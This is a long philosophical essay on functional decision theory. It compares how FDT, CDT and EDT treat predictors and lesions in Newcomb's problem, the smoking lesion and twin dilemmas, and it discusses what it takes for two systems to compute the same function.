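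This predictor belongs with the lesion under the causal criterion, even though the problem has boxes and money. The agent's genes were fixed at conception, so no later commitment will change them. Her situation is the one Eells described, with the gene as the common cause of the forecast and her decision. A CDT agent wouldn't pay to be bound to one-box, and Omega would often be wrong about carriers of the gene who had bound themselves. Newcomb's predictor, as Yudkowsky describes it, forecasts the choices of people who have bound themselves as easily as anyone else's.

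If the gene only gives people a taste for taking both boxes, an FDT agent should also two-box, for the same reason that she ignores a forecast based on eye colour. But suppose Omega can read a person's whole decision procedure from her genome and work out what it will return. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, his forecast then depends on her decision because he acts on an accurate representation of her decision function, so she should one-box. The causal criterion still groups him with the lesion, because a commitment made in adulthood doesn't change the genome he reads.

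The same disagreement arises in a case of Meacham's, where an almost perfect predictor makes a forecast before the agent is born. Meacham points out that a CDT agent who can bind herself will still two-box and get only $1,000, because she cannot influence the forecast. He uses the case to show that the ability to bind oneself doesn't rescue CDT from the complaint that its followers end up poor. The case also shows that the precommitment argument depends heavily on when the predictor acts. An FDT agent one-boxes whether the forecast is made a day before she chooses or a century before she is born, as long as it rests on an accurate model of her.

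A lesion can also depend on an agent's decision function, as a prediction does. Suppose that a habit of deciding to smoke damages an artery, whether or not the person ever manages to light a cigarette, and that the damage leads to cancer. A CDT agent would pay to commit herself to refraining before the habit formed. An FDT agent can agree, provided that her earlier decisions were outputs of the same function in the same kind of situation, because the damage then depends on what that function returns. Yudkowsky and Soares explain their verdict on smoking by saying that the cancer isn't evaluating the agent's decisions, but that is also true in this case.

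### A copied twin and an independent one

Suppose the agent is about to play the psychological twin prisoner's dilemma against a copy of herself that nobody has made yet. If she resolves to cooperate before the copying, her twin will have the same resolution, and each will get $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. A CDT agent would pay for the ability to make such a resolution. After the copying, it would be useless to her because it would change only her own choice. The commitment also has to be a change of mind, because a contract that only forced her to cooperate would leave the twin free to defect, and she would get nothing. If she changes her mind before the copying, her disposition causally affects the twin's choice, so the causal criterion and FDT agree.

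The precommitment test and FDT disagree if the twin arose independently. Suppose that the human and the alien from Yudkowsky and Soares's example, who compute the same function but have no shared history, face each other in a prisoner's dilemma, and each knows that they reason alike. Changing the human's disposition would never change the alien's, so a CDT agent in her position would never pay to commit herself to cooperating. The alien's choice is therefore like the lesion by the causal criterion. But the alien is clearly an instance of her decision function, so an FDT agent cooperates.

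The precommitment argument therefore supports a line between lesions and predictors, but a causal one that differs from FDT's. The two lines agree about Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem, so the verdicts there are no evidence for FDT's line over the causal one. The lines differ because they involve different suppositions. Someone who binds herself changes how she will later choose, while the FDT agent supposes that her present way of choosing gave a different answer.

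Yudkowsky and Soares call the precommitment argument an "initial argument" for the possibility of one-boxing and smoking, so they can say they meant it only to show that some difference exists. Their remarks about aliens make clear that they don't want subjunctive dependence to rest on a common cause. This makes the mismatch explicit, but it doesn't explain why an agent should follow their line where it diverges from the precommitment test. They also say that FDT agents don't need binding commitments because they can "simply adopt the optimal predisposition on the fly". This would explain why an FDT agent one-boxes without signing anything, but not why she cooperates with the alien, since a CDT agent wouldn't regard cooperation as the best predisposition even in advance.

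In a note, Meacham briefly considers a theory that coordinates different agents without relying on a causal link between them. A "global" strategy assigns a strategy to every possible agent, and each agent should play her part in the best one. This would help two agents who wanted the same outcome. But if each rates global strategies by her own payoffs, the human ranks highest the one where she defects and the alien cooperates, which gives her $1,001,000. The alien ranks the reverse highest, so both defect. The theory would recommend cooperation only if it required agents who reason alike to have the same strategy.

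A functional decision theorist could change the commitment in a similar way. Suppose someone offers to fix what the agent's decision function returns wherever anyone computes it. A CDT agent would pay to make it return "cooperate", because her purchase would cause the alien to cooperate too. But she would also pay for a commitment not to smoke if it came with surgery to remove the lesion, so her willingness to buy a package doesn't show that its parts belong together. To explain why the alien's choice belongs in the package and the surgery doesn't, the functional decision theorist needs the notion of a shared function, which the precommitment argument had seemed not to need.

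## How the difference enters the calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares build the idea of a shared function into a formal decision rule by giving the output of the agent's function its own variable. An FDT agent applies the same rule in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem, but to a different graph in each.

### The rule and its inputs

Under all three theories, an agent evaluates an option by building a hypothetical, an imagined world in which she takes it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, because the agent builds them from her beliefs but doesn't have to believe them.

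An EDT agent imagines an act by conditioning on it, which requires only a probability distribution P over the variables that matter to her. A CDT agent instead intervenes on the variable Act, which also requires a causal graph G, a diagram whose arrows show which variables cause which. She picks the act a with the highest E[V | do(Act = a)], the expected value of the outcome's utility V given that intervention.

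An FDT agent also intervenes, but on a different variable. Her distribution covers the values of mathematical functions as well as physical facts. It might include a variable for 6288 + 1048, for example, with most of the probability on 7336. One of these variables stands for the output of FDT when run on her own distribution, graph and observations x. Her rule is:

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

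The expression on the left stands for the act she ends up performing. Inside the "do", the same expression names a variable in her model, which she can set to each act in turn without knowing its true value. Her model must therefore contain a variable named after the model itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this circularity is harmless, because the logician Stephen Kleene proved that data structures can contain accurate representations of themselves.

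Ideally, an FDT agent would have an operator that takes any logical sentence, even a false one, and gives the probabilities that would hold if it were true. For example, she could use it to find how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. Yudkowsky and Soares don't know how to define such an operator, so they give the agent a dependence graph that already shows what changes when the value of a logical variable changes. CDT agents also start with a graph, but Judea Pearl has worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has done the same for the noncausal arrows an FDT agent needs.

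### Newcomb's problem

In the FDT agent's graph for Newcomb's problem, the arrows run:

- from the output of her decision function to her act
- from the output of her decision function to the prediction
- from the predictor's accuracy to the prediction
- from the prediction to the contents of box B
- from her act and the contents of box B to the payoff

To evaluate one-boxing, she sets the output to "one-box" and follows the arrows. Her act becomes one-boxing, and so does the prediction unless the predictor errs, so box B is full with probability 0.99. Setting the output to "two-box" instead leaves box B full with probability only 0.01. These probabilities give the familiar expected payoffs of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

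One objection is that she can follow this reasoning and become 99% sure that the box is full, so she should then take both. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that to evaluate two-boxing, she has to suppose that her function returns "two-box", and in that case the box is probably empty. She is confident of the million only because her function returns "one-box", so she can't carry that confidence over to the case where it returns "two-box".

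They answer the dominance argument in the same way. In their view, a CDT agent who changes the act but not the prediction is like someone who imagines a working calculator showing 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum remains 7336. They add that any method of building hypotheticals has its own notion of dominance, and that under EDT's method, refraining from smoking "dominates". A causal decision theorist will answer that only her notion holds fixed what the agent can't affect, but the two sides disagree about whether the prediction is among those things.

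### Two utility functions

Unlike the CDT agent, the FDT agent can't get her graph for the smoking lesion problem by renaming the variables. She first has to represent how the lesion makes people smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that it changes their goals. Agents with and without the lesion have the same utility function, except that smoking is worth $1,000 to those with it and −$1 to those without it. If the lesion interfered with reasoning instead, carriers wouldn't be following FDT, and it would make little sense to ask what an FDT agent does when she has the lesion.

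Because her goals are among the inputs to her decision, there are two decision functions that the agent might be running. The lesion settles which one it is, and she can't tell. (Strictly, these are one function, FDT, applied to two different inputs, but Yudkowsky and Soares call them two decision functions and give each its own variable.) Call them the carrier's function and the non-carrier's function. The arrows in her graph run:

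- from the lesion and the outputs of both functions to her act
- from the lesion and luck to cancer
- from her act and cancer to the payoff

Her act is whatever the carrier's function returns if she has the lesion, and whatever the non-carrier's function returns if she doesn't.

Suppose that she has the lesion, and so is in fact running the carrier's function. Let p be her credence that she has the lesion, and q her credence that the non-carrier's function returns "smoke". She sets the output of the carrier's function to "smoke" and then to "refrain". No arrow leads from that output to the lesion, so p stays the same. An agent with the lesion has a 1% chance of escaping cancer, worth $10,000, and an agent without it has a 99% chance, worth $990,000. Her sums are:

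- smoking: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- refraining: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

The second terms are identical because, if she doesn't have the lesion, the carrier's function doesn't control her act, and changing what it returns makes no difference. Smoking is therefore better by p × $1,000. The non-carrier's function returns "refrain", because smoking would cost its owner $1, so the correct value of q is 0. If p is 0.5, smoking is worth $500,500 and refraining $500,000.

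Once she sees that she is going to smoke, she can infer that she is a carrier, since only the carrier's function returns "smoke". That is terrible news and lowers the expected value of her situation to $11,000. But with p at 1, smoking is still better by the full $1,000, so she has no reason to change her mind.

### One arrow

The lesion graph has no arrow from the output of the carrier's function to cancer. Suppose one adds it, so that a carrier has a 99% chance of cancer if her function returns "smoke" and a 1% chance if it returns "refrain". Non-carriers still have a 1% chance either way. With q at 0, the sums become:

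- smoking: p × $11,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000
- refraining: p × $990,000 + (1 − p) × $990,000

Refraining is now better by p × $979,000. If p is 0.5, refraining is worth $990,000 and smoking is worth $500,500. The gap between one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem is also $979,000. A weaker arrow would still change the advice, as long as returning "smoke" raises a carrier's risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

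If one deletes the arrow from the function's output to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, the probability that box B is full no longer depends on that output, and two-boxing is better by $1,000.

| Does an arrow run from the function's output to the hidden fact? | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion problem (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | one-box, by $979,000 | refrain, by $489,500 |
| No | two-box, by $1,000 | smoke, by $500 |

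Yudkowsky and Soares draw an arrow from the output of the agent's decision function to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but they draw no arrow from that output to the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. An FDT agent applies the same rule to both problems, so the difference between its verdicts comes from the graphs. A causal decision theorist could adopt that rule, deny that the prediction depends on the output, and still two-box. The case for treating the predictor and the lesion differently is therefore only as good as the case for drawing the arrow in one graph and not the other, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't derive either graph from anything more basic.

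### Tracking an output and fixing a function

The graphs suggest one way to describe the difference: the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on what the agent's function returns, while the lesion in the smoking lesion problem fixes which function she runs. This description doesn't rely on the verdicts in the two problems or on whether money or health is at stake. It also explains how the lesion can be so closely related to smoking without depending on the decision to smoke.

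However, the function an agent runs also determines what it returns on a given input. The carrier's function returns "smoke" on her input by mathematical necessity, so anything that gives a person this function and input also makes "smoke" her output. The predictor may rely on the same fact by finding out which function the agent runs and then working out what it returns.

To separate the two cases, we have to keep the function the same and suppose that it returned a different output, which would change the prediction but not the lesion. This is a counterpossible, because the same function cannot return a different output for the same input. The contrast between tracking a function's output and fixing the function itself is therefore no clearer than reasoning from impossible suppositions.

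Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding counterpossibles with a variant, FDT′, in which the agent asks what would happen if she used a different decision function. They reject it because the predictor has forecast the function she actually uses. To make the forecast match, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which brings back the counterpossible. FDT′ also has trouble with the smoking lesion problem, where only people without the lesion run the non-carrier's function. If the agent supposes that she runs that function and reasons back to the cause, she must suppose that she doesn't have the lesion, so she refrains. She smokes only if she holds the lesion fixed while she changes the function.

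A prediction can also play the lesion's role. Yudkowsky and Soares analyse a version of Newcomb's problem from Drescher in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if she forecasts that the agent will leave box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The graph has separate variables for the output of the agent's function on seeing a full box B and its output on seeing an empty one. The prediction determines which output controls the agent's act, just as the lesion determines whether the carrier's function controls a smoker's act. But the prediction also depends on the output for a full box, so the FDT agent leaves the $1,000 behind even when she can see the million. She calculates $990,010 for returning "one-box" on seeing a full box and $11,000 for returning "two-box", assuming she takes both boxes if box B is empty.

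So the lesion's role as a switch is not enough to make it lesion-like. It also matters that the lesion's presence doesn't depend on what the function returns, which the missing arrow represents.

Comparing groups of people who follow different decision theories gives some evidence for this claim without involving impossible suppositions. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for EDT agents and two-boxing for CDT agents, and is usually right about both. The lesion is presumably as common among people who refrain from smoking on principle as among people who don't, so in a population of refrainers it is no longer correlated with smoking. The forecast changes with people's choices, while the rate of disease doesn't. This is good evidence about how predictors and lesions work, but it compares people who run different functions. The functional decision theorist still has to infer from it what would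 differ if one person's function had returned something else.

### Ignorance of one's own desires

Yudkowsky and Soares's calculation helps show what Eells found contrived. The agent uses a utility function on which smoking is worth $1,000, yet assigns probability 1 − p to having the other utility function. They describe the function she uses as a black box to her.

According to the tickle defence, an EDT agent who knows that she would enjoy a cigarette already takes p to be 1, or close to it. Smoking is then worth $11,000 to her and refraining $10,000, so she smokes. The forum post *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT* defends EDT this way, although its author had previously used the case against EDT. The reference page *Smoking Lesion* calls the usual presentation needlessly confusing and recommends a version about toxoplasmosis.

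Not everyone finds such ignorance far-fetched. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* points out that many popular psychological theories hold that unknown desires drive people's acts, and that the axioms Ahmed uses to derive an agent's beliefs and desires from her preferences don't imply that she knows what they are. Ahmed had suggested that the agent would discover a desire to smoke by deliberating. The problem remains only if she can carry out the whole calculation without noticing which act it favors.

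An FDT agent smokes whether or not she knows her desires. Yudkowsky and Soares need the assumption that she doesn't know them only for the comparison with EDT.

### Smoking robots

In the forum post *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski tried to repair the smoking lesion problem. He thought the original was ill-posed for the reason Yudkowsky and Soares give, that EDT agents with the lesion wouldn't smoke. His agents are robots with two modules. One holds the robot's beliefs but has no information about its goals. The other combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to evaluate acts. The robots can't observe themselves doing this, which blocks the tickle defence.

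Half of the robots are smoke-lovers, which gain 10 units of utility from smoking, and the other half lose 1 from smoking. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Any robot that is destroyed loses 100. Each robot knows all this except its own type, and each tries every option at least a tiny fraction of the time, so they can always learn what smokers are like.

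If the smoke-lovers follow EDT, they can't settle on never smoking. The only smokers would then be robots of both types who were experimenting, so smoking wouldn't be evidence of a robot's type, and smoke-lovers would prefer to smoke. They can't settle on always smoking either, because almost every smoker would then be doomed, and they would prefer not to smoke. They end up smoking slightly more often than the others, at the rate that makes them indifferent between smoking and not smoking. With equal numbers of each type, this happens when they smoke one and a half times as often. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover instead of 50%. The extra 10 percentage points of risk lower expected utility by 10 units, which exactly cancels the pleasure of smoking.

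The EDT smoke-lovers rarely smoke, but the hunter destroys them anyway, so they get about −100. CDT smoke-lovers smoke and get −90. Unlike in the original problem, the evidence that deters the EDT robots from smoking is accurate in a population of robots like them. Demski adds that letting an EDT robot choose its policy when it is created wouldn't help, because it would already know as much then as it does later.

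An FDT smoke-lover reasons as in the lesion problem. The hunter's list doesn't depend on what the robot's function returns, and the robot gives herself an even chance of being a smoke-lover, so smoking is better by 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the hunter had compiled the list by forecasting which robots would decide to smoke, the robot would include an arrow from her function's output to the list and would not smoke. The repaired problem is therefore better evidence than the original that an agent should ignore some correlations, but it is not evidence about which correlations depend on the agent's function. Demski said that he was setting aside cases like Newcomb's problem.

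He also admitted that the robots are badly designed, and that the lesson might be to avoid agents that don't know their own goals rather than to adopt CDT. In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, he considered agents who choose probabilities for their acts, give every act at least a small probability, and meet a condition like Jeffrey's ratification rule. He argued that CDT and EDT give such agents the same advice.

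In the comments on the robot problem, Johannes Treutlein used the same kind of ignorance to argue against CDT. In his version, a smoke-lover who smokes gets 10 if the hunter destroys her and −90 if not. Other robots always get −100 from smoking, and any robot that refrains gets 0. As before, the hunter destroys all and only the smoke-lovers. A CDT smoke-lover who thinks she is equally likely to be either type calculates 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 for smoking, and refrains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that only a smoke-lover would have any motive to smoke, so she expects about 10 from smoking, and smokes.

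Treutlein thinks the fault lies in the calculations, not the causal graph. The robot considers the possibility that she isn't a smoke-lover but still values it with a smoke-lover's utility function. Yudkowsky and Soares's lesion calculation has the same oddity because it assigns $1,000 to a non-carrier's cigarette. This does no harm there because that term is the same whether the agent smokes or refrains.

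The term also drops out of an FDT agent's calculation in Treutlein's case. Her function controls her act only if she is a smoke-lover, so smoking is better by 0.5 × 10, and she smokes. She chooses as the CDT agent does in Demski's problem and as the EDT agent does in Treutlein's, and gets the better payoff in both. She makes these choices because she treats the hidden fact as determining which function controls her act, and they don't require an arrow from her function to the hunter's list. A CDT agent who intervenes on her act alone doesn't treat the hidden fact this way.

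Another commenter defended the CDT verdict by retelling Treutlein's case as a story about a magic sword. The sword helps good people do heroic things but makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. Someone who doesn't know which she is and believes that most people are evil seems right to leave it alone. If she felt a warm glow at the thought of wielding it, she could infer that she was good, but the problem gives her no such feeling. A functional decision theorist can reply that if the good person's function returns "take it", only good people pick up the sword. The reply works only if good and evil people run different functions, and if each person's calculation uses goals that can't be reflected in her beliefs.

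## When two systems compute the same function

The reply about the magic sword works only if good and evil people run different functions, while an FDT agent has reason to cooperate with her twin only if they run the same one. She therefore needs to know when two systems compute the same function, and the answer can reverse her choice. In Treutlein's version of Demski's robot problem, smoking beats refraining by 5 for a smoke-lover if the two types of robot run different functions. If one function controls both types, a robot that imagines it returning "smoke" has to imagine it doing so whichever type she is. She then values smoking at −40, as a CDT agent does, and refrains.

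The smoking lesion problem is less sensitive to whether two systems compute the same function. If one function controls both carriers and non-carriers, smoking is better by $1,000 instead of p × $1,000. It is still better because there is no arrow from the function to the lesion.

### Mappings, algorithms and programs

Under the loosest standard, two systems count as the same if they give the same output for every input. A stricter standard also requires the same algorithm, meaning the same steps. Someone who multiplies a number by seven through repeated addition gets the same outputs as someone who uses long multiplication, but follows a different algorithm. The strictest standard requires the same program, with the same instructions in the same language.

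Yudkowsky and Soares let their two calculators differ in design, so by "function" they seem to mean the mapping from inputs to outputs. Commenters in the forum thread *I want to review FDT are my criticisms legitimate* disagreed about whether this is enough. One wanted a decision theory to recognise when two procedures reach the same answers by different methods. Another replied that mappings don't help explain how an agent could learn that her choices and someone else's are correlated, because she learns this by forming beliefs about what computation the other is running.

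A mapping also needs a range of inputs. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer ten problems with two options each, so two agents who agree on all ten are unlikely to do so by luck. If there were only one problem, everyone who one-boxes would compute the same function, and so would a coin that landed on a side marked "one box".

A paradox in the June 2026 blog post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* shows the problem with such a loose standard. An agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against someone who was psychologically identical to her until the dilemma, and who defects. Since the other player defects, she does better by defecting too. But then both give the same answer, so they are running the same algorithm, and she should cooperate. If she cooperates, their answers differ, so they are running different algorithms, and she should defect. The blogger anticipates the objection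 that she can't base her choice on the other player's and still be running the same algorithm. He asks us to suppose that she doesn't, and to consider which act she has most objective reason to perform.

The circularity arises only if the players' answers determine whether their algorithms are the same. If the steps they follow determine it, it is fixed before either of them chooses. If the other player defects after following the same steps from the same starting point, the agent will defect too. If the two procedures differ, FDT gives her no reason to cooperate. Two players who both followed FDT correctly from the same starting point would cooperate, so neither would face a twin who defects.

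A functional decision theorist should therefore require an instance to follow the same function as the agent over many inputs and to be working on the same input.

### One different belief

FDT's formula makes the second requirement very strict, because the variable the agent sets, FDT(P, G, x), is defined by her exact probabilities, graph and observations. A twin with one different belief has a different P, so the twin's choice is, strictly speaking, the value of a different variable. The same is true if the agent sits in a red room and her twin in a blue one, because their observations differ.

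*Cheating Death in Damascus* has the same tension. Levinstein and Soares describe agents as instantiations of a decision algorithm "combined with credences and utilities", where credences are degrees of belief. Yet they conclude that the twin in their prisoner's dilemma would cooperate if the agent did, even though she runs only "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm.

Two FDT agents face Newcomb's problem. One thinks the predictor is 99% accurate, and the other thinks it is 98% accurate. One-boxing has a higher expected payoff by $979,000 for the first and by $959,000 for the second. Their reasoning is identical apart from the figures, and it would be strange for either to imagine changing her mind while the other did not. But FDT's formula gives them different variables, and setting one changes the other only if someone has drawn arrows connecting them.

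The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raised the general problem in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), a blog post based on his referee's report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. He asks whether an agent who supposes that FDT gave a different answer to one decision problem can hold fixed its answer to another. If she can't, Schwarz points out, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in a different kind of problem. But if she can, she may hold fixed the choice of a twin who has one different belief, and defect.

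A commenter under the June 2026 post showed how to link some inputs that differ. In his example, the agent sits in a red room and runs on a programming language called C. Her twin sits in a blue room and runs on another language, which swaps upper- and lower-case letters but is otherwise the same. The agent argues as follows:

1. Suppose that FDT returns "cooperate" in her situation. Some sequence of computing steps leads to that answer.
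2. If she swaps "red" and "blue" throughout the sequence, every step is still valid. So FDT also returns "cooperate" in the blue room.
3. Translating a program between the two languages never changes what it does. So her twin cooperates.
4. The same argument shows that if FDT returns "defect" in her situation, her twin defects.

She therefore cooperates. The colour of the room is irrelevant in the exact sense that exchanging the colours leaves the computation valid. The argument also applies when the inputs differ, whereas the blogger thinks FDT gives advice only when they are identical. He holds that it gives none on Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation. But the argument doesn't cover the two agents who disagree about the predictor's accuracy. The figure 99% enters the sums differently from 98%, so swapping them doesn't turn one valid calculation into the other.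 Most real twins, and most real predictors, would have differences of this kind.

### The foreign calculator

An agent who has settled how much two systems must share still has to determine which function each computes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that there may be no fact of the matter.

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever the ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever the ordinary one shows a minus. For 2 + 2, the ordinary calculator shows 4 and the foreign one shows −4. If the minus sign means the same thing in both countries, the foreign calculator returns the negative of the sum, which is a different function. If a minus sign marks a positive number in the foreign country, both calculators add and differ only in notation. He thinks that all we have are two physical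 processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we interpret their outputs.

MacAskill applies this to a predictor who simulates the agent. Whether the simulation runs the agent's algorithm also depends on how one interprets its inputs and outputs, and he regards the choice of interpretation as arbitrary. FDT then recommends one-boxing under one interpretation and two-boxing under another. He believes the same problem would affect any account of when algorithms are similar, or of when one algorithm's output depends on another's.

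A commenter on MacAskill's essay replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a one-to-one translation maps what one does to what the other does. If the agent answers in English and her simulation in French, she can compare the pair "one-box" and "une boîte" with the pair "two-box" and "deux boîtes", and she prefers the first. The simulation also differs from her in weight, power use and when it runs, but those things don't matter in Newcomb's problem.

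This reply handles the example because, on either reading of the minus sign, each display determines the other, so both would have changed if the sum had come out differently. The agent also doesn't need to know what the simulation's output means. The predictor fills box B if the simulation ends in one physical state and leaves it empty if it ends in another, whichever state we call "two-box".

A functional decision theorist could even accept that the foreign calculator computes a different function, and say that it has to work out the sum before putting the wrong sign on the answer. A critic might object that the ordinary calculator could just as well be working out the foreign answer and correcting the sign. But the agent doesn't need to choose between these descriptions, because the two displays vary together under both.

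The French translation is harmless because the dictionary existed before anyone asked about the predictor. If people may invent a translation afterward to fit whatever happened, MacAskill's worry returns in a more serious form.

### Rocks, walls and the US economy

Philosophers of mind had already argued over invented translations. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. A rock warming in the sun, for example, passes through a series of physical states, and one can label those states with the states of any such machine, in the order the machine would go through them. John Searle made a similar point about the wall behind him, which contains so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of a word-processing program.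 Both used these arguments against the theory that having a mind consists of running the right program.

If any labelling of a system's states is enough for it to count as computing a function, FDT can no longer distinguish lesions from predictors. Suppose the carrier's artery is damaged and her function returns "smoke". If we label the damaged state "smoke" and a healthy state "refrain", the artery computes her function. When she supposes that her function returned "refrain", she must also suppose that her artery is healthy, so she doesn't smoke.

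David Chalmers replied in 1996 that Putnam's labels fit only what the rock actually did. He argued that an object implements a machine only if it would also have gone through the right states had it started in a different state or received a different input, and only if its parts correspond to the parts of the machine's states. The artery fails this test. If the agent's goals changed so that smoking cost her a dollar, her function would return "refrain", but the artery would stay damaged. A simulation of the agent passes, because it would return "refrain" if the predictor entered the new goals.

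Mechanistic accounts, such as Gualtiero Piccinini's, add that a system computes only if it is a mechanism whose job is to process its states according to a rule. A calculator meets this condition, but a rock doesn't. In Piccinini's version, whether a mechanism computes depends on how it processes those states, not on what anyone takes them to mean.

| What it takes to compute a function | Is the damaged artery an instance? | Do the two calculators compute the same function? | Is an economy that happens to match an instance? |
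|---|---|---|---|
| Any labelling of states will do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The labels must also fit other inputs (Chalmers) | No | Yes, given a translation of the signs | Only if it would match on other inputs too |
| The system must have the job of computing it (Piccinini) | No | No, since they produce different marks | No |

The mechanistic account determines most definitely which systems compute a given function, but under it an English-speaking agent and her French-speaking simulation compute different functions. To use it, a functional decision theorist would have to add a rule about which translations to allow. Chalmers's account suits FDT better because it allows translations and excludes the artery, but it lets one system implement many functions at once.

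The economy in the last column is MacAskill's example. He expects almost any account of physical computation to imply that very many processes run very many algorithms, because physical states can be mapped to computational ones in several ways. Suppose a process underlying part of the US economy is isomorphic to FDT's algorithm. An agent who imagines FDT returning something else must then imagine a different economy as well as a different forecast. The change in the economy could easily outweigh the money in the boxes, though it has nothing to do with her choice. Demski replied that a successful account of FDT shouldn't have this consequence, and that avoiding it is one of the main difficulties in finding such an account.

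How likely two systems are to compute the same function depends on how finely one distinguishes functions. An economy is very unlikely to match a complicated function across thousands of inputs. But an agent who picks the larger of two numbers shares that function with every auction in which the higher bid wins. A strict standard for sameness excludes the auctions, but it also excludes a twin who differs from the agent in one belief.

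A functional decision theorist also can't dismiss the economy as an accidental match, because she counts the alien, who reached the same decision theory as the human without any shared history, as computing the same function. She might say that the alien and the human agree because they are working out the same question, whereas the economy merely ends up in matching states. That seems to be a real difference, but it concerns why the two outputs match. She would have to show why it affects whether one output would have changed with the other.

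### Whose choice the agent supposes to be different

Schwarz points out that when an FDT agent evaluates smoking, she supposes that FDT recommends smoking, not just that she herself smokes. That is a claim about every FDT agent in the same situation, at any time. He uses a case called Procreation to show how odd this is.

A man deciding whether to have children is certain that having them would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant probability that the man would not exist, and he would much prefer a miserable existence to none. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children, and that FDT agents in this case have much worse lives than CDT agents.

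Suppose, for illustration, that the man values a happy life without children at 100, a miserable life with them at 40 and never having existed at 0. Let r be his probability that his father's choice came from the same function on the same input. If his function returns "have children", he gets 40. If it returns "don't", he gets 100 only if his father's choice was independent of his, so the expected value is (1 − r) × 100. He therefore has children if r is above 0.6, even though he is alive whatever he does.

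FDT's verdict in Procreation depends on how finely we distinguish the inputs to the decision function. The father had other memories and lived in another decade, so his beliefs and observations were different from his son's. On FDT's exact indexing, the two choices are values of different variables and r is 0, so the man doesn't have children. Procreation is a problem for a functional decision theorist who groups inputs loosely, and she has a reason to, because she wants an agent to cooperate with a twin who is only roughly similar.

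Schwarz asks why the agent doesn't suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in the problem she faces. This supposition could be true, because some possible agents choose that act, whereas a fixed function could not have returned something else. He says that Yudkowsky and Soares hold fixed the agent's certainty that she follows FDT without explaining why.

His alternative would give the expected answer in several cases. If the agent in Newcomb's problem had been the kind who one-boxes, a good predictor would have foreseen it. If the man in Procreation had been the kind who has no children, his father would still have had children. But the alternative also removes the link between the human and the alien, since changing what kind of agent the human is wouldn't change the alien. So it comes close to the causal line from the precommitment test, and a functional decision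 theorist who accepted it would give up the cases where her theory differs from that line.

She can instead defend the verdict in Procreation. If every generation of a family decides alike, a family that refuses to have children leaves nobody to enjoy the happier life, but Schwarz compares only men who already exist. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, which uses Procreation against FDT, objects to such defences in general. On this view, everyone agrees that some kinds of agent do better on average, but a decision theory is supposed to identify which choices are rational, not what kind of agent to be. The disagreement is then about what a decision theory is for, and finding out who counts as an instance won't resolve it.

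### Minds and priors

In further replies to MacAskill, Demski says he thinks he needs facts about which computations are occurring whether or not he accepts FDT. He holds that whether an organism is suffering depends on the computations taking place in it, not on the material that carries them out. He also needs such facts to reason about which of several observers he might be. Someone who denies that they exist, he says, can't hold a computational theory of mind.

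Searle would have agreed with that conditional and rejected the theory of mind, so the reply can persuade only people who already find the theory plausible. The two theories also depend on different facts. Two people can both be in pain while their brain processes differ greatly in detail, so a theory of suffering can group computations loosely. To apply FDT, we need to know whether another system is running the same function on the same input, or something close enough that the two systems' outputs vary together. Even a theory that identified exactly which systems suffer might not settle that question.

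Demski's other reply is that the agent's dependence graph may be subjective. Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, already accept that no objective fact dictates an agent's starting probabilities. Demski suggests that the same holds for what would differ if a function returned something else. The agent then needs a view about what computes her function, but there is no fact that her view has to match. He concedes that less indeterminacy would still be better.

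This would answer MacAskill's complaint that FDT yields no advice, because any agent with a graph could get advice from it. But the line between lesions and predictors would then depend on the agent's graph. Someone whose graph had an arrow from her decision function to the lesion would refrain from smoking, and her choice would be correct under FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares could say only that they draw the graph differently.

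### Learning one output from the other

Another answer to MacAskill's puzzle relies on knowledge instead of interpretation. The commenter who linked the red and blue rooms said that the two calculators run the same algorithm because knowing what one displays helps a person work out what the other displays. He admitted that this test works only for computations hard enough for someone to notice the shortcut, since anybody can add 2 and 2 without looking at a foreign calculator. But the test can still work for the agent, who only has to find instances of herself and doesn't know what she will do while she is still evaluating her options.

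The test handles the foreign calculator well, and it counts a simulation as an instance whatever language the simulation uses. But it may also count the lesion as an instance, since learning that you are going to smoke gives you information about your arteries.

The blogger presses this objection in the June 2026 post. He argues that FDT becomes a version of EDT if an agent asks how much she would expect to get on learning that her algorithm returned each option. Such an agent would one-box even if the predictor went only by a gene that correlates with two-boxing, and she would refrain from smoking in the smoking lesion problem.

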